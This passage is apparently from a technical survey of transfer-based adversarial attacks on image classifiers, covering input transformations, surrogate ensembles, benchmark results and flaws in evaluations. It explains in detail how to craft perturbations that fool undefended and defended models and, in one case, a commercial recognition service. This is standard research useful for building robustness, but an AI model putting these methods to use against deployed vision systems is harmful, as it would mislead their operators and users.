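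Xie and colleagues took the idea of transforming inputs from data augmentation, which reduces overfitting by training a network on altered images. Random resizing and padding was already used as a defence because it disrupts many perturbations. They also tried rotation and flipping, but examples made with resizing and padding transferred best. For examples built on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4, the success rate was 14.8% with I-FGSM alone, 35.5% after adding the transformation, 36.6% after adding momentum and 63.9% after adding both. All four attacks fooled the surrogate 99.9% of the time.

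DEM, a later version of DIM, averages the gradients of several copies of the image, each resized by a different factor. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, its mean success rate on the seven undefended victim models is 76.4%, compared with 50.9% for DIM.

Resizing can weaken attacks that use an adversarially trained surrogate. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) kept the attack fixed and compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained surrogate. Across four ImageNet victims, DIM raised the ordinary surrogate's average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% but lowered the adversarially trained one's from 76.0% to 65.7%. Their measurements suggest that the transformation shifts the gradient by a similar amount on both kinds of surrogate. Their candidate explanation is that averaging then removes noise from the ordinary surrogate's gradient, but an adversarially trained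 surrogate has little noise to remove, so only the harmful shift remains. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 images, although the ordinary surrogate gained much less. On CIFAR-100, the effect was at most 1.5 points and its direction did not hold.

The adversarially trained surrogate was the stronger of the two even with DIM on, but a defender who tested against it with DIM on would underestimate the attack by about ten points.

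### Translation and the smoothing shortcut

TIM, the translation-invariant method, looks for a perturbation that works at many positions of the image. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, maximise a weighted sum of losses,

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, L\left(f(T_{ij}(x')), y\right)$$

where $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, and larger shifts get smaller weights. With shifts of up to 7 pixels each way, this takes 225 gradients per step.

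TIM avoids computing a gradient at every shifted image by assuming that the surrogate's gradient stays nearly the same when the image shifts slightly. The attacker computes the gradient only at the unshifted image, shifts copies of it, and averages them with the same weights. This is the same as convolving the gradient with a kernel $W$ made of the weights, so TIM replaces $\nabla L(x_t)$ with $W * \nabla L(x_t)$.

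Take a row of five pixels, shifts of at most one pixel, and weights of ¼, ½ and ¼:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Gradient moved one pixel left | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gradient moved one pixel right | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Weighted average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.20 |

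The attack now raises pixel 2, which the original gradient would have lowered, because both of its neighbours have positive gradients. The perturbation becomes smoother across the image.

To justify the shortcut, Dong and colleagues shifted 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels and found that the loss of four networks changed smoothly. This tests the loss, but the shortcut depends on the gradient staying in place when the image moves. If a network's loss were the same at every shift, its gradient would move with the image. In the example, shifting the image one pixel to the right would give the gradient in the third row, and moving that gradient back would restore the original −0.20 at pixel 2. Every shifted image would then give the original gradient after this correction, so there would be no reason to smooth it.

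Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, found that adversarial perturbations for a given image and model often work poorly when shifted.

TIM's gains may therefore come from the smoothing itself. Dong and colleagues note that ordinary networks have very noisy gradients, while defended models' gradients follow what people see in the image more closely. A smoother perturbation may therefore work better against defended models. With a 15 by 15 kernel and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TIM raised MI-FGSM's average success rate against eight defences from 14% to 30%.

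The benchmark shows a similar split. TIM raises MI-FGSM's success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure and from 17.9% to 25.4% against HGD, but lowers its mean on the undefended victims from 34.3% to 31.1%. Liang and colleagues, however, found a gain on undefended victims, from 42.3% to 49.0%. Kernel size may explain the disagreement, since Dong and colleagues used a smaller kernel, 7 by 7, for undefended models.

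### Scaling, mixing and shuffling

SIM, the scale-invariant method, makes several copies of an image by multiplying all its pixel values by different factors, then averages the copies' gradients. A factor of 0.5, for example, gives a darker copy. The assumption is that brightness barely affects the surrogate's loss. Backpropagating through the multiplication also scales each copy's gradient by its factor, so darker copies count for less in the average if their gradients are otherwise equal in size.

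Darkening moves an image along a straight line towards black. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) extends this to lines towards 27 plain colours, made from three levels in each colour channel. The attack, PAM, ranks the colours by how well they transfer on a development set and combines the gradients from the best. It averages 58.9% on the benchmark's seven undefended victims, compared with 48.5% for SIM.

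Admix adds a faint copy of an image from another class to the input image. At a weight of 0.2, an added pixel of 150 raises an input pixel of 100 to 130. The attacker keeps the original label, so the added image must be too faint to change the class. Admix probably helps because the perturbation has to work even when features of other classes are present.

Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) changes the layout of the image by cutting it into blocks, shuffling them and rotating each slightly. It averages the gradients over 20 such copies. A shuffled photograph of a dog loses the dog's outline but keeps patches of fur, an ear and an eye, so BSR relies on the surrogate recognising the class from local parts. Wang and colleagues credit its success to making different models attend to more consistent areas of the image. Its mean on the undefended victims is 84.5%, 34 points above DIM's.

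### Combining transformations

*The Ultimate Combo* (2023) tested 46 data augmentations in place of the six that earlier attacks had used. Attacks using simple colour changes transferred about as well as those using the best existing transformations. When an attack used several augmentations side by side, adding more mostly improved transfer.

*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) proposes L2T, which chooses combinations of transformations during the attack, whereas earlier methods apply the same kind of transformation at every step. L2T uses a pool of operations, each with a probability of selection. At every step, the attacker draws operations from the pool, updates the image with the resulting gradients, and then adjusts the probabilities. Finding the best probabilities would require solving a second optimisation problem inside the attack, so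 L2T approximates the solution with a single update.

OPS, which stands for operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimization, draws its combinations at random. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, start with common data augmentations, SIM's scaling and DIM's resizing and padding, and chain up to four of these operations together. They also add random noise $\delta$ to the image before transforming it, as the gradient methods do when they sample neighbours. The noise can change each value by up to 48, three times the perturbation budget. With $N_e$ noise samples and $N_p$ chains of operations for each, the gradient at each step is

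$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N_e N_p + 1}\left[\nabla L(x_t) + \sum_{\delta}\sum_{op} \nabla L\left(op(x_t + \delta)\right)\right]$$

Guo and colleagues call this "model augmentation". Transforming an image before passing it to the surrogate is equivalent to using a slightly different model, so they use many random transformations in place of many unseen victim models. They argue that the victims are close to the surrogate, defining the distance between two models as the difference in their average loss. By that measure, all accurate classifiers are close together, even if they make completely different mistakes. The argument therefore does not explain why an example that fools the surrogate's variants should fool a particular victim.

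Their experiments give a more concrete explanation of the gains. They used ResNet-18 as the surrogate and tested on seven other undefended models:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Success on ViT | Mean of the seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCS (the first version of MEF) | 200 | 43.3% | 71.1% |
| OPS, 5 × 5 samples per step (default) | 260 | 58.7% | 81.1% |
| OPS, 10 × 10 samples | 1,010 | 71.2% | 88.1% |
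| OPS, 30 × 30 samples | 9,010 | 76.3% | 91.3% |

OPS beats NCS by ten points with only slightly more gradients, so transforming the neighbours seems to help beyond just sampling them. Using about 35 times as many gradients adds another ten points. Most of that extra computation achieves little, since success on ViT levels off at about 20 × 20 samples, or 4,010 gradients. The default version of OPS is also only two points ahead of L2T, which averages 79.0% in the same test.

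OPS is a poor choice with very few samples because DIM and DEM transfer better for the same running time. Guo and colleagues attribute this to most of OPS's other operations being less effective than DIM's resizing. A small random sample of operations may not include resizing.

### Results on the same victims

These are the benchmark's success rates, in percent, for untargeted examples built on ResNet-50. All the attacks use MI-FGSM's momentum.

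| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 34.3 |
| TIM | 57.9 | 46.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 31.1 |
| SIM | 70.2 | 64.4 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 36.9 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 48.5 |
| DIM | 71.0 | 66.2 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 45.3 | 50.9 |
| Admix | 79.9 | 77.7 | 67.7 | 32.5 | 49.3 | 62.5 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
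| DEM | 93.1 | 89.3 | 91.0 | 48.2 | 63.5 | 78.2 | 71.4 | 76.4 |
| BSR | 96.8 | 95.6 | 90.8 | 54.3 | 79.9 | 89.3 | 84.7 | 84.5 |
| L2T | 95.1 | 94.2 | 90.7 | 63.2 | 80.6 | 88.0 | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 96.5 |

OPS nearly closes the gap in average success rate between the three convolutional networks (98.7%) and the four transformers (94.8%). It also performs much better against some defences. Its success rate against DiffPure is 88.9%, while no other input transformation in the benchmark exceeds 46.5%. Against the adversarially trained model AT, it reaches 60.9%, about 21 points above I-FGSM.

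As with the gradient methods, newer attacks are often no better than older ones. Nine of the fifteen attacks that Wang and colleagues list after DEM have a lower mean than DEM. The best gradient method, MEF, has a mean of 86.7%, and only OPS has a higher one, although Wang and colleagues conclude that input transformations often outperform gradient methods.

Liang and colleagues timed several attacks on one graphics card, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their seven victims are not the same as the benchmark's:

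| Attack | Copies per step | Seconds per image | Mean of the seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 20 | 0.7 | 73.8% |
| PIA | 20 | 0.7 | 80.5% |
| L2T | up to 225 | 8.1 | 89.5% |
| OPS | 200 | 6.3 | 92.2% |

OPS and L2T transfer best but take about nine to eleven times as long as BSR. Six seconds per image is still acceptable for an attacker who needs only a few. PIA beats BSR by almost seven points in the same time, so the choice of transformation matters even when the number of copies is equal.

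### Targeted attacks

The Everywhere Attack, a targeted method, divides the image into small regions and attacks them both individually and together. Features of the target class should then appear in whichever part of the image a victim model relies on.

In the benchmark's targeted test, with 300 steps on ResNet-50, L2T averages 56.6% and the Everywhere Attack 41.3%. These averages include the five defences and the surrogate, which both attacks fool almost every time. On the seven undefended victims, L2T averages 77.6% and the Everywhere Attack 54.0%. Wang and colleagues describe the Everywhere Attack as the state of the art, but in their own results L2T does better on all seven, though it was not made for targeted attacks. L2T may need far more computation, since 300 steps at 225 copies per step would take 67,500 gradients per image.

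L2T and the Everywhere Attack almost always fail against four of the five defences. L2T's targeted success rate is 0.2% against AT, 0% against randomised smoothing, 2.7% against NRP and 2.9% against DiffPure. The exception is HGD, where L2T reaches 86.8% and the Everywhere Attack 56.3%.

The benchmark also reports targeted success rates of 36% to 70% for OPS against the defences, but these figures most likely count any wrong label as a success. OPS averages only 23.7% on the undefended victims, and every other attack in the same table scores 0.2% or less against AT, where OPS is listed at 45.2%. In the untargeted test, AITL, another input transformation, scores 45.8% against AT and 36.9% against randomised smoothing, close to the 45.2% and 36.3% listed as targeted rates for OPS.

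### What each transformation assumes about the data

Photographs meet most of the assumptions behind these methods, so it is easy to overlook them. Other kinds of data may not:

| Method | What it does | What the data must allow |
|---|---|---|
| DIM, DEM | Resizes and pads | Values lie on a regular grid, so that resizing can fill in values between them. Size does not affect the class, and an empty border has no meaning. |
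| TIM | Smooths the gradient in place of shifting the input | Neighbouring values play similar roles and can change together. Small shifts do not affect the class. |
| SIM | Multiplies every value by the same factor | Zero is a neutral value, as black is in a photograph. Overall strength does not affect the class. |
| Admix | Adds a faint second example | The sum of two examples is still a valid input, and the stronger one determines the class. |
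| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | Local texture or parts identify the class, whatever their order. |
| L2T, OPS | Combine many operations | Several different operations leave the class unchanged, even one after another. OPS also needs the class to survive random noise. |
| Everywhere Attack | Attacks many small regions | Features of the target class can appear anywhere in the input. |

A skeleton, for example, has no grid of pixels to resize, and there is no meaningful value halfway between an elbow and a knee.

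An attacker can partly check whether a transformation will help before building any adversarial examples, by transforming clean inputs and measuring how many the surrogate still classifies correctly. High accuracy on these inputs does not guarantee better transfer. If Jiang and Chen's explanation is right, the surrogate's gradient must also be noisy enough for averaging to help.

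## Ensembles of surrogate models on images

An input transformation makes one surrogate behave like many slightly different models, while an ensemble attack uses several real models and looks for one perturbation, within the usual budget, that fools all of them. A single model's gradient reflects both weaknesses that many models share and quirks of that model. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of ResNet-50 will probably do little to VGG-16. Requiring the perturbation to fool both models favours shared weaknesses, which the victim model may also have.

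Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turn this intuition into a bound by treating the surrogates as a sample from all the models that the attacker might face. Write $L_E(x)$ for the surrogates' average loss on an image and $L_P(x)$ for the average over the whole population of models. The attacker finds the image $\hat{x}$ with the highest $L_E$, but wants the image $x^*$ with the highest $L_P$. Since $L_E(x^*)$ cannot exceed $L_E(\hat{x})$,

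$$L_P(x^*) - L_P(\hat{x}) \le \left[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)\right] + \left[L_E(\hat{x}) - L_P(\hat{x})\right] \le 2\max_x \left|L_P(x) - L_E(x)\right|$$

The attack therefore loses little effectiveness on the population if the surrogates' average loss is close to the population's average loss on every permitted image. Four convolutional networks may represent other convolutional networks well but be a poor sample of a population that includes transformers.

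### Three ways to combine the models

Let $p_k(y \mid x)$ be the probability that model $k$ gives the true label, and $l_k(x)$ its logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. With $K$ equally weighted models, the attacker can average the probabilities, the logits or the losses:

$$L_{prob} = -\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k(y \mid x), \qquad L_{logit} = -\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} l_k(x)\Big)_y, \qquad L_{loss} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k(y \mid x)$$

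*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) credits the first rule to Liu and colleagues (2016) and the other two to the paper that introduced MI-FGSM.

The rules can give gradients that point in different directions. For example, suppose there are two models and only two labels. Model A still gives the true label a probability of 0.9, while model B already misclassifies the image and gives it 0.02. The attacker wants to lower each model's margin, which is the true label's logit minus the other label's logit. Raising the first pixel value by one unit lowers A's margin by 0.6 but raises B's by 0.2. Raising the second by one unit lowers A's margin by 0.2 but raises B's by 0.6.

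| What the attacker averages | Weight on A's margin | Weight on B's margin | Gradient for the first value | Gradient for the second value | Attack moves the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.098 | 0.021 | +0.054 | +0.007 | up, up |
| Logits | 0.350 | 0.350 | +0.140 | −0.140 | up, down |
| Losses | 0.050 | 0.490 | −0.068 | −0.284 | down, down |

Differentiating each formula gives the weights, which are $p_k(1-p_k)/(p_A+p_B)$ for probabilities and $(1-p_k)/2$ for losses. For logits, both weights are $(1-0.3)/2$, because the averaged logits give the true label a probability of 0.3.

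Averaging losses gives almost all the weight to model B, which is already fooled. Averaging probabilities favours A here, but would favour B if A's probability were 0.999, because the softmax is nearly flat at that point. Averaging logits weights both margins equally, however confident each model is. Xiong and colleagues average logits in their experiments because this had worked best in earlier tests.

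### When the models disagree

Xiong and colleagues measured very low cosine similarity between different models' gradients for the same image. Their attack, SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble), tries to stop these differences from steering the attack. At each step it computes the ensemble gradient $\bar{g}$ at the current image $x_t$, then makes a series of trial moves on a copy $\tilde{x}$. For each trial move it picks one model $k$ at random and uses

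$$\tilde{g} = \nabla L_k(\tilde{x}) - \left(\nabla L_k(x_t) - \bar{g}\right)$$

The bracket measures how far model $k$'s gradient differed from the ensemble's at the starting point. Suppose the ensemble gradient for one pixel value is +0.1 and model $k$'s is +0.5, an excess of 0.4. If model $k$'s gradient at the trial image is +0.3, the corrected gradient is −0.1. SVRE accumulates the corrected gradients and uses the total to update the real image. With four models and 16 trial moves, SVRE computes 36 gradients per step, nine times as many as plain averaging.

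Xiong and colleagues held out one of four convolutional networks at a time and attacked it with the other three. Compared with plain averaging, SVRE raised the average success rate from 62.8% to 79.0% with I-FGSM and from 84.1% to 93.6% with MI-FGSM. In a further test on adversarially trained victims, giving plain averaging more steps did not close the gap, and its success rate fell as the number of steps grew.

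AdaEA, the adaptive ensemble attack, gives more weight to models whose gradients already work on the others. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, take a trial step along each model's gradient in turn. If $x^{(i)}$ is the image after a step along model $i$'s gradient, they score model $i$ by

$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne i} \frac{L_k(x^{(i)})}{L_k(x^{(k)})}$$

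AdaEA gives more weight to surrogate models whose steps also raise the loss of the other models. For each pair of models, it divides the loss that model $i$'s step causes on model $k$ by the loss that model $k$'s own step causes. It averages these fractions for each model $i$, and a softmax with scaling factor $\beta$ turns the averages into weights. At the usual $\beta = 10$, two models with averages of 0.9 and 0.8 get weights of 73% and 27%. AdaEA also compares the models' gradients at every pixel and sets the combined gradient to zero where the gradients conflict strongly.

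With two convolutional networks and two transformers as surrogates, AdaEA raised the average success rate on CIFAR-10 from 26.6% with plain averaging to 45.1%, but on ImageNet only from 46.4% to 49.4%. In the same paper, when combined with momentum, SVRE reached 23.0% on CIFAR-10, against 37.1% for plain averaging. This comparison may be unfair to SVRE, because Chen, Yin and colleagues gave it four trial moves per step, which they called the default, whereas Xiong and colleagues used four per model, or 16 for an ensemble of this size.

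The common weakness attack (CWA) looks for an image that lies close to a loss maximum of every surrogate, in a region where their loss surfaces, as functions of the input, are flat. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, approximate each model's loss around its nearest optimum $p_i$ by a quadratic with Hessian $H_i$. If sharpness and distance are uncorrelated across models, the average loss of attack strength away from these optima is at most

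$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|H_i\|_F\right] \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - p_i\|_2^2\right]$$

where $\|H_i\|_F$ measures how sharply the surface curves. CWA tries to reduce both factors. For flatness, each step begins with a small move that makes the image less adversarial, much as RAP does. The attack then visits the models one after another, taking a small step along each one's gradient, and uses the total displacement to update the image.

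Attacking the models in sequence matters because each model's gradient is computed on an image already changed by the steps for the previous models. After a small step $\beta g_j$ along model $j$'s gradient, model $i$'s gradient is roughly $g_i + \beta H_i g_j$. Averaged over both orders, the extra term is proportional to the gradient of $g_i \cdot g_j$, so the attack also moves towards images where the models' gradients align.

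Chen, Zhang and colleagues used four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models as surrogates, including the small transformer XCiT-S12. Against a larger adversarially trained XCiT, CWA raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 19.8% to 71.7%. They explain that CWA succeeds when any one surrogate resembles the victim, while plain averaging lets the other surrogates outweigh it. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes LEA2, which also mixes standard, weakly robust and robust models.

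### Many surrogates from one network

Other methods make several surrogates from a single trained network. Ghost Networks randomly drops units throughout the network (dropout) and perturbs its skip connections, which carry signals past a block of layers. Each random draw gives a slightly different "ghost" model without further training. LGV (large geometric vicinity) trains the network further at a high learning rate, saves several versions along the way, and attacks them in random order.

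Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, sample the surrogates from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over the network's weights $\theta$ given its training data $D$. The attack, which the benchmark calls MBA (more Bayesian attack), maximises the expected loss and approximates it with $M$ sampled networks:

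$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(f_{\theta_m}(x), y)$$

The exact posterior of a deep network is intractable, so Li and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian, optionally after fine-tuning the network for this purpose. One fine-tuning run can supply any number of surrogates. They report an average success rate on ImageNet roughly 19 points above earlier attacks. A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), adds input augmentations, which makes the attack equivalent to using infinitely many surrogates on varied inputs. TASAR, an attack on skeletal action recognition, also uses a Bayesian surrogate.

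### Results on the transformer victims

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues lists ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates for all its untargeted ensemble attacks. Only the four vision transformers then remain as undefended victims:

| Attack | Likely surrogates | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 22.8 |
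| Ghost Networks | Variants of ResNet-50 | 18.2 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 9.9 | 24.7 |
| CWA | Four networks | 23.9 | 35.7 | 49.3 | 49.9 | 39.7 |
| LGV | Variants of ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 35.8 | 58.8 | 55.9 | 44.6 |
| AdaEA | Four networks | 32.1 | 51.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 | 54.1 |
| SVRE | Four networks | 31.5 | 49.7 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 54.2 |
| Plain averaging | Four networks | 32.2 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 54.4 |
| MBA | Variants of ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 60.7 | 87.3 | 82.1 | 71.0 |

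The second column differs in part from the benchmark's own list. Wang and colleagues describe Ghost Networks, LGV and MBA as attacks that start from one surrogate, and the success rates fit that description. Plain averaging fools Inception-v3 99.5% of the time, as expected for a surrogate, but Ghost Networks fools it only 51.6% of the time and LGV 80.6%. MBA reaches 96.5% on Inception-v3 in this test, but in the targeted test it reaches only 39.4% on Inception-v3, compared with 97.1% on ResNet-50. MBA beats plain averaging by almost 17 points, and if all three attacks used ResNet-50 alone, it does so with a quarter as many base networks.

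Ghost Networks' 9.9% on Swin looks like an error, since it is far below the attack's other results and below I-FGSM's 15.7%. On the other three transformers, Ghost Networks averages 29.7%, compared with 21.1% for MI-FGSM.

Wang and colleagues' results hardly support their conclusion that methods which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients outperform equal-weight averaging. They cite AdaEA, SVRE, CWA and SMER, the last of which uses reinforcement learning to set the weights. Over all thirteen models, AdaEA averages 67.1%, equal-weight averaging 66.8%, SVRE 66.2%, SMER 65.3% and CWA 59.7%. On the transformers alone, only SMER of the four beats equal-weight averaging, by 0.9 points.

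The choice of surrogates may explain why AdaEA gains so little. On CIFAR-10, Chen, Yin and colleagues found that it added 26.6 points against transformers when the surrogates were two convolutional networks and two transformers, but only 2.8 when they were three convolutional networks. The benchmark's four surrogates are all convolutional. In its own tests, CWA benefited from a surrogate that resembled the victim, which the benchmark also lacks. This absence would explain why CWA has no advantage here, but not why it falls 15 points behind plain averaging.

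Using four surrogates more than doubles MI-FGSM's success on the transformers, but improving the attack on one surrogate can achieve more. With ResNet-50 alone, the gradient method MEF averages 81.6% on the same victims, and the input transformation OPS averages 94.8%. An attacker can also combine the two approaches. Xiong and colleagues used Admix with resizing and smoothing against three adversarially trained models. The average success rate was 74.3% with one surrogate, 95.5% with plain averaging over four, and 97.9% with SVRE.

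### The collapse of targeted attacks

In the benchmark's targeted test, plain averaging reaches the chosen label at least 98.9% of the time on the surrogates ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, but only 40.4% of the time on VGG-16, also a surrogate. Against the transformers, it succeeds on 0.0% of examples for ViT, 0.6% for PiT, and 0.9% for both Visformer and Swin. After 300 steps, the perturbation has probably overfitted to the ensemble, much as I-FGSM overfits to one model.

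SVRE and AdaEA do not reliably fool either the transformers or the convolutional networks. On the transformers, SVRE averages 3.9% and AdaEA less than 0.1%. On the four convolutional networks, SVRE's best result is 50.2%, on VGG-16, while AdaEA reaches 78.2% on Inception-v3 but at most 19.9% on the other three. These rates suggest that the optimisation itself failed, perhaps because the settings did not suit a long targeted attack.

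MBA averages 40.7% on the transformers. SASD-WS, a targeted method that trains the surrogate to have a flatter loss surface and approximates an ensemble of pruned networks, averages 38.0%. Both are well behind the input transformation L2T, which averages 73.7% on the same victims with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate.

### Adding more surrogates

Targeted attacks can still benefit from much larger ensembles. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, drew between 1 and 64 surrogates at random from a varied pool and attacked seven other classifiers, using 100 images, five target labels and a budget of 8/255. They combined CWA with SSA, a transformation that alters the image's frequencies. The targeted success rate followed

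$$\text{success rate} = a \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates and $a$ and $C$ are fitted constants. Every doubling thus adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 to 64 surrogates helps as much as going from 1 to 2. The pattern must level off as success nears 100%. It is also only a statistical trend, because with few surrogates the result depends heavily on which ones the attacker happens to draw.

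Larger ensembles raised attack success by more than 30 points against ordinary classifiers. Although every surrogate was an ordinary classifier, success also rose against defences, by more than 20 points for adversarially trained models, 30 for DiffPure and 70 for HGD.

Plain averaging with MI-FGSM also improved with more surrogates, but much less. As the ensemble grew, the models' gradients cancelled out until their average was close to zero and the attack stalled. CWA and SVRE avoided this, and both followed the logarithmic pattern. How they handle conflicting gradients may therefore matter more with dozens of models than with the benchmark's four.

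Liu and colleagues also prove that, for $T$ independently drawn surrogates, the gap in expected loss between the attacker's image and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. They acknowledge that public ImageNet models are not independent, and that they found the logarithmic pattern empirically and did not derive it from the theorem. Yao and colleagues' bound allows for dependence. It shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ surrogates but grows when their weights depend on one another, so adding near-copies of one network tightens it less than adding unrelated models.

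Yao and colleagues also split the expected loss into two parts. For a squared-error loss, it equals the loss of the models' average prediction plus the variance of their predictions. If the true label is 1 and two models predict −1 and 0, their losses are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The average prediction of −0.5 has a loss of 2.25, and the variance is 0.25. Yao and colleagues call the variance "diversity" and conclude that attackers should choose diverse surrogates. However, the identity only describes how models respond to a finished adversarial example. It does not show that a more diverse ensemble will produce a better example.

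The experiments used 54 small networks, attacking up to 18 at once, and tested the adversarial examples on a ResNet-18. Success rose with the number of surrogates on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the variance was about one-hundredth of the loss of the average prediction and sometimes fell as the ensemble grew, so it had almost no effect on the result.

Adding a poorly matched surrogate can even do harm. Chen, Yin and colleagues tested several ensembles on CIFAR-10, with these average success rates:

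| Surrogates | Plain averaging, convolutional victims | Plain averaging, transformer victims | AdaEA, transformer victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | 50.9% | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| The same three and a transformer | 57.3% | 22.5% | 30.6% |
| Three transformers | 36.7% | 69.8% | 72.7% |
| The same three and a convolutional network | 43.8% | 54.5% | 72.8% |

Adding ResNet-18 to the three transformer surrogates lowered plain averaging's success on transformer victims by 15 points but did not change AdaEA's. The victims were larger versions of those three surrogates, an unusually close match, and adding ResNet-18 made the ensemble less similar to them. An attacker who does not know the victim's design cannot count on such a match, and so has more reason to mix model types.

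Memory and time also limit how many models an attacker can use. The selective ensemble attack in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) uses only some of the available models at each step and changes the selection between steps. With MI-FGSM and a pool of four models, using two per step gave an average success rate of 44.4%, compared with 45.2% for all four. Using two models also cut the running time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes and memory use from 18.4 to 11.2 gigabytes.

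## How far attacks transfer between image classifiers, and why

OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, uses only ResNet-50 to craft its adversarial images, yet they fool seven other undefended classifiers 96.5% of the time. Such figures support the common view that attacks transfer well between image models, but they apply to untargeted attacks on undefended models, with a generous perturbation budget and often hundreds of gradient computations per image.

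The input transformation L2T gives a fuller picture, because the benchmark runs it both untargeted and targeted. These are its success rates, in percent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Victim | Untargeted, 10 steps | Targeted, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks (mean) | 93.3 | 82.8 |
| Four vision transformers (mean) | 79.6 | 73.7 |
| HGD | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| NRP | 80.2 | 2.7 |
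| AT | 48.6 | 0.2 |
| DiffPure | 42.1 | 2.9 |
| RS | 39.6 | 0.0 |

After NRP has cleaned an image, the classifier is still usually wrong, but it almost never gives the label the attacker wanted.

### Architectures, defences and deployed services

Attacks built on ResNet-50 transfer better to convolutional networks than to transformers, but attacks built on a transformer show little of the reverse pattern. TGR, one of the benchmark's ten attacks built on ViT, dampens extreme gradients inside the transformer. It fools the four convolutional networks 68.9% of the time and the three other transformers 68.5%. All ten attacks fool VGG-16, a convolutional network, more often than they fool the transformer PiT. Similarity to the surrogate therefore cannot be the only factor, and some victims must simply be easier to fool. VGG-16's errors on clean images may account for part of the difference.

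Clean errors matter most for AT, the adversarially trained model. Wang and colleagues do not report its error rate on clean images, but nearly all of their untargeted attacks, weak or strong, have success rates between 38% and 51% against it. The lowest is 38.4%, so the clean error is probably close to 38%. If so, I-FGSM turns only about 3% of AT's correct answers into errors, and the best gradient method, MEF, about 15%.

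Adversarial training stops most transfer attacks, but two do much better. OPS scores 60.9%, and DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack, scores 70.8%. AT already misclassifies 38% of clean images, so OPS overturns about 37% of its correct answers and DRA about 53%.

There is little evidence from deployed services. The 2016 test on Clarifai.com used 100 images and more distortion than current tests allow. Zhang and colleagues attacked Baidu Cloud's image recognition service, which distinguishes more than 100,000 categories, with 60 images built on Inception-v3. They counted an attack as successful if the service's top answer was wrong and, by a stricter measure, if all of its top five were wrong. Their attack, AFA, beat the others by at least five percentage points on both measures. With 60 images, five points is three images, too few to rank the attacks reliably. The test shows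 that examples built on a public network can mislead a commercial service.

### Faults in the evaluations

Wang and colleagues list several faults in how researchers evaluate transfer attacks. The first is that some papers compare a new method only with older or less suitable baselines, which explains why many recent attacks do worse than earlier methods in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within one category and then testing whether attacks from different categories work together. This makes it easier to see what a new technique adds, but an attacker would want the best method from any category.

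Testing an attack on old model weights may also make it look stronger. Torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained vision models, has updated its ResNets with versions trained on more heavily altered images, and these are more robust.

Another fault is testing images before saving them to a file, which matters most at small budgets. Saving rounds each pixel value by at most half a level, which is small beside a budget of 16 levels but a quarter of a budget of 2. Of the two recommended file formats, PNG preserves the rounded values, while JPG compression changes them further, and some researchers use it as a defence.

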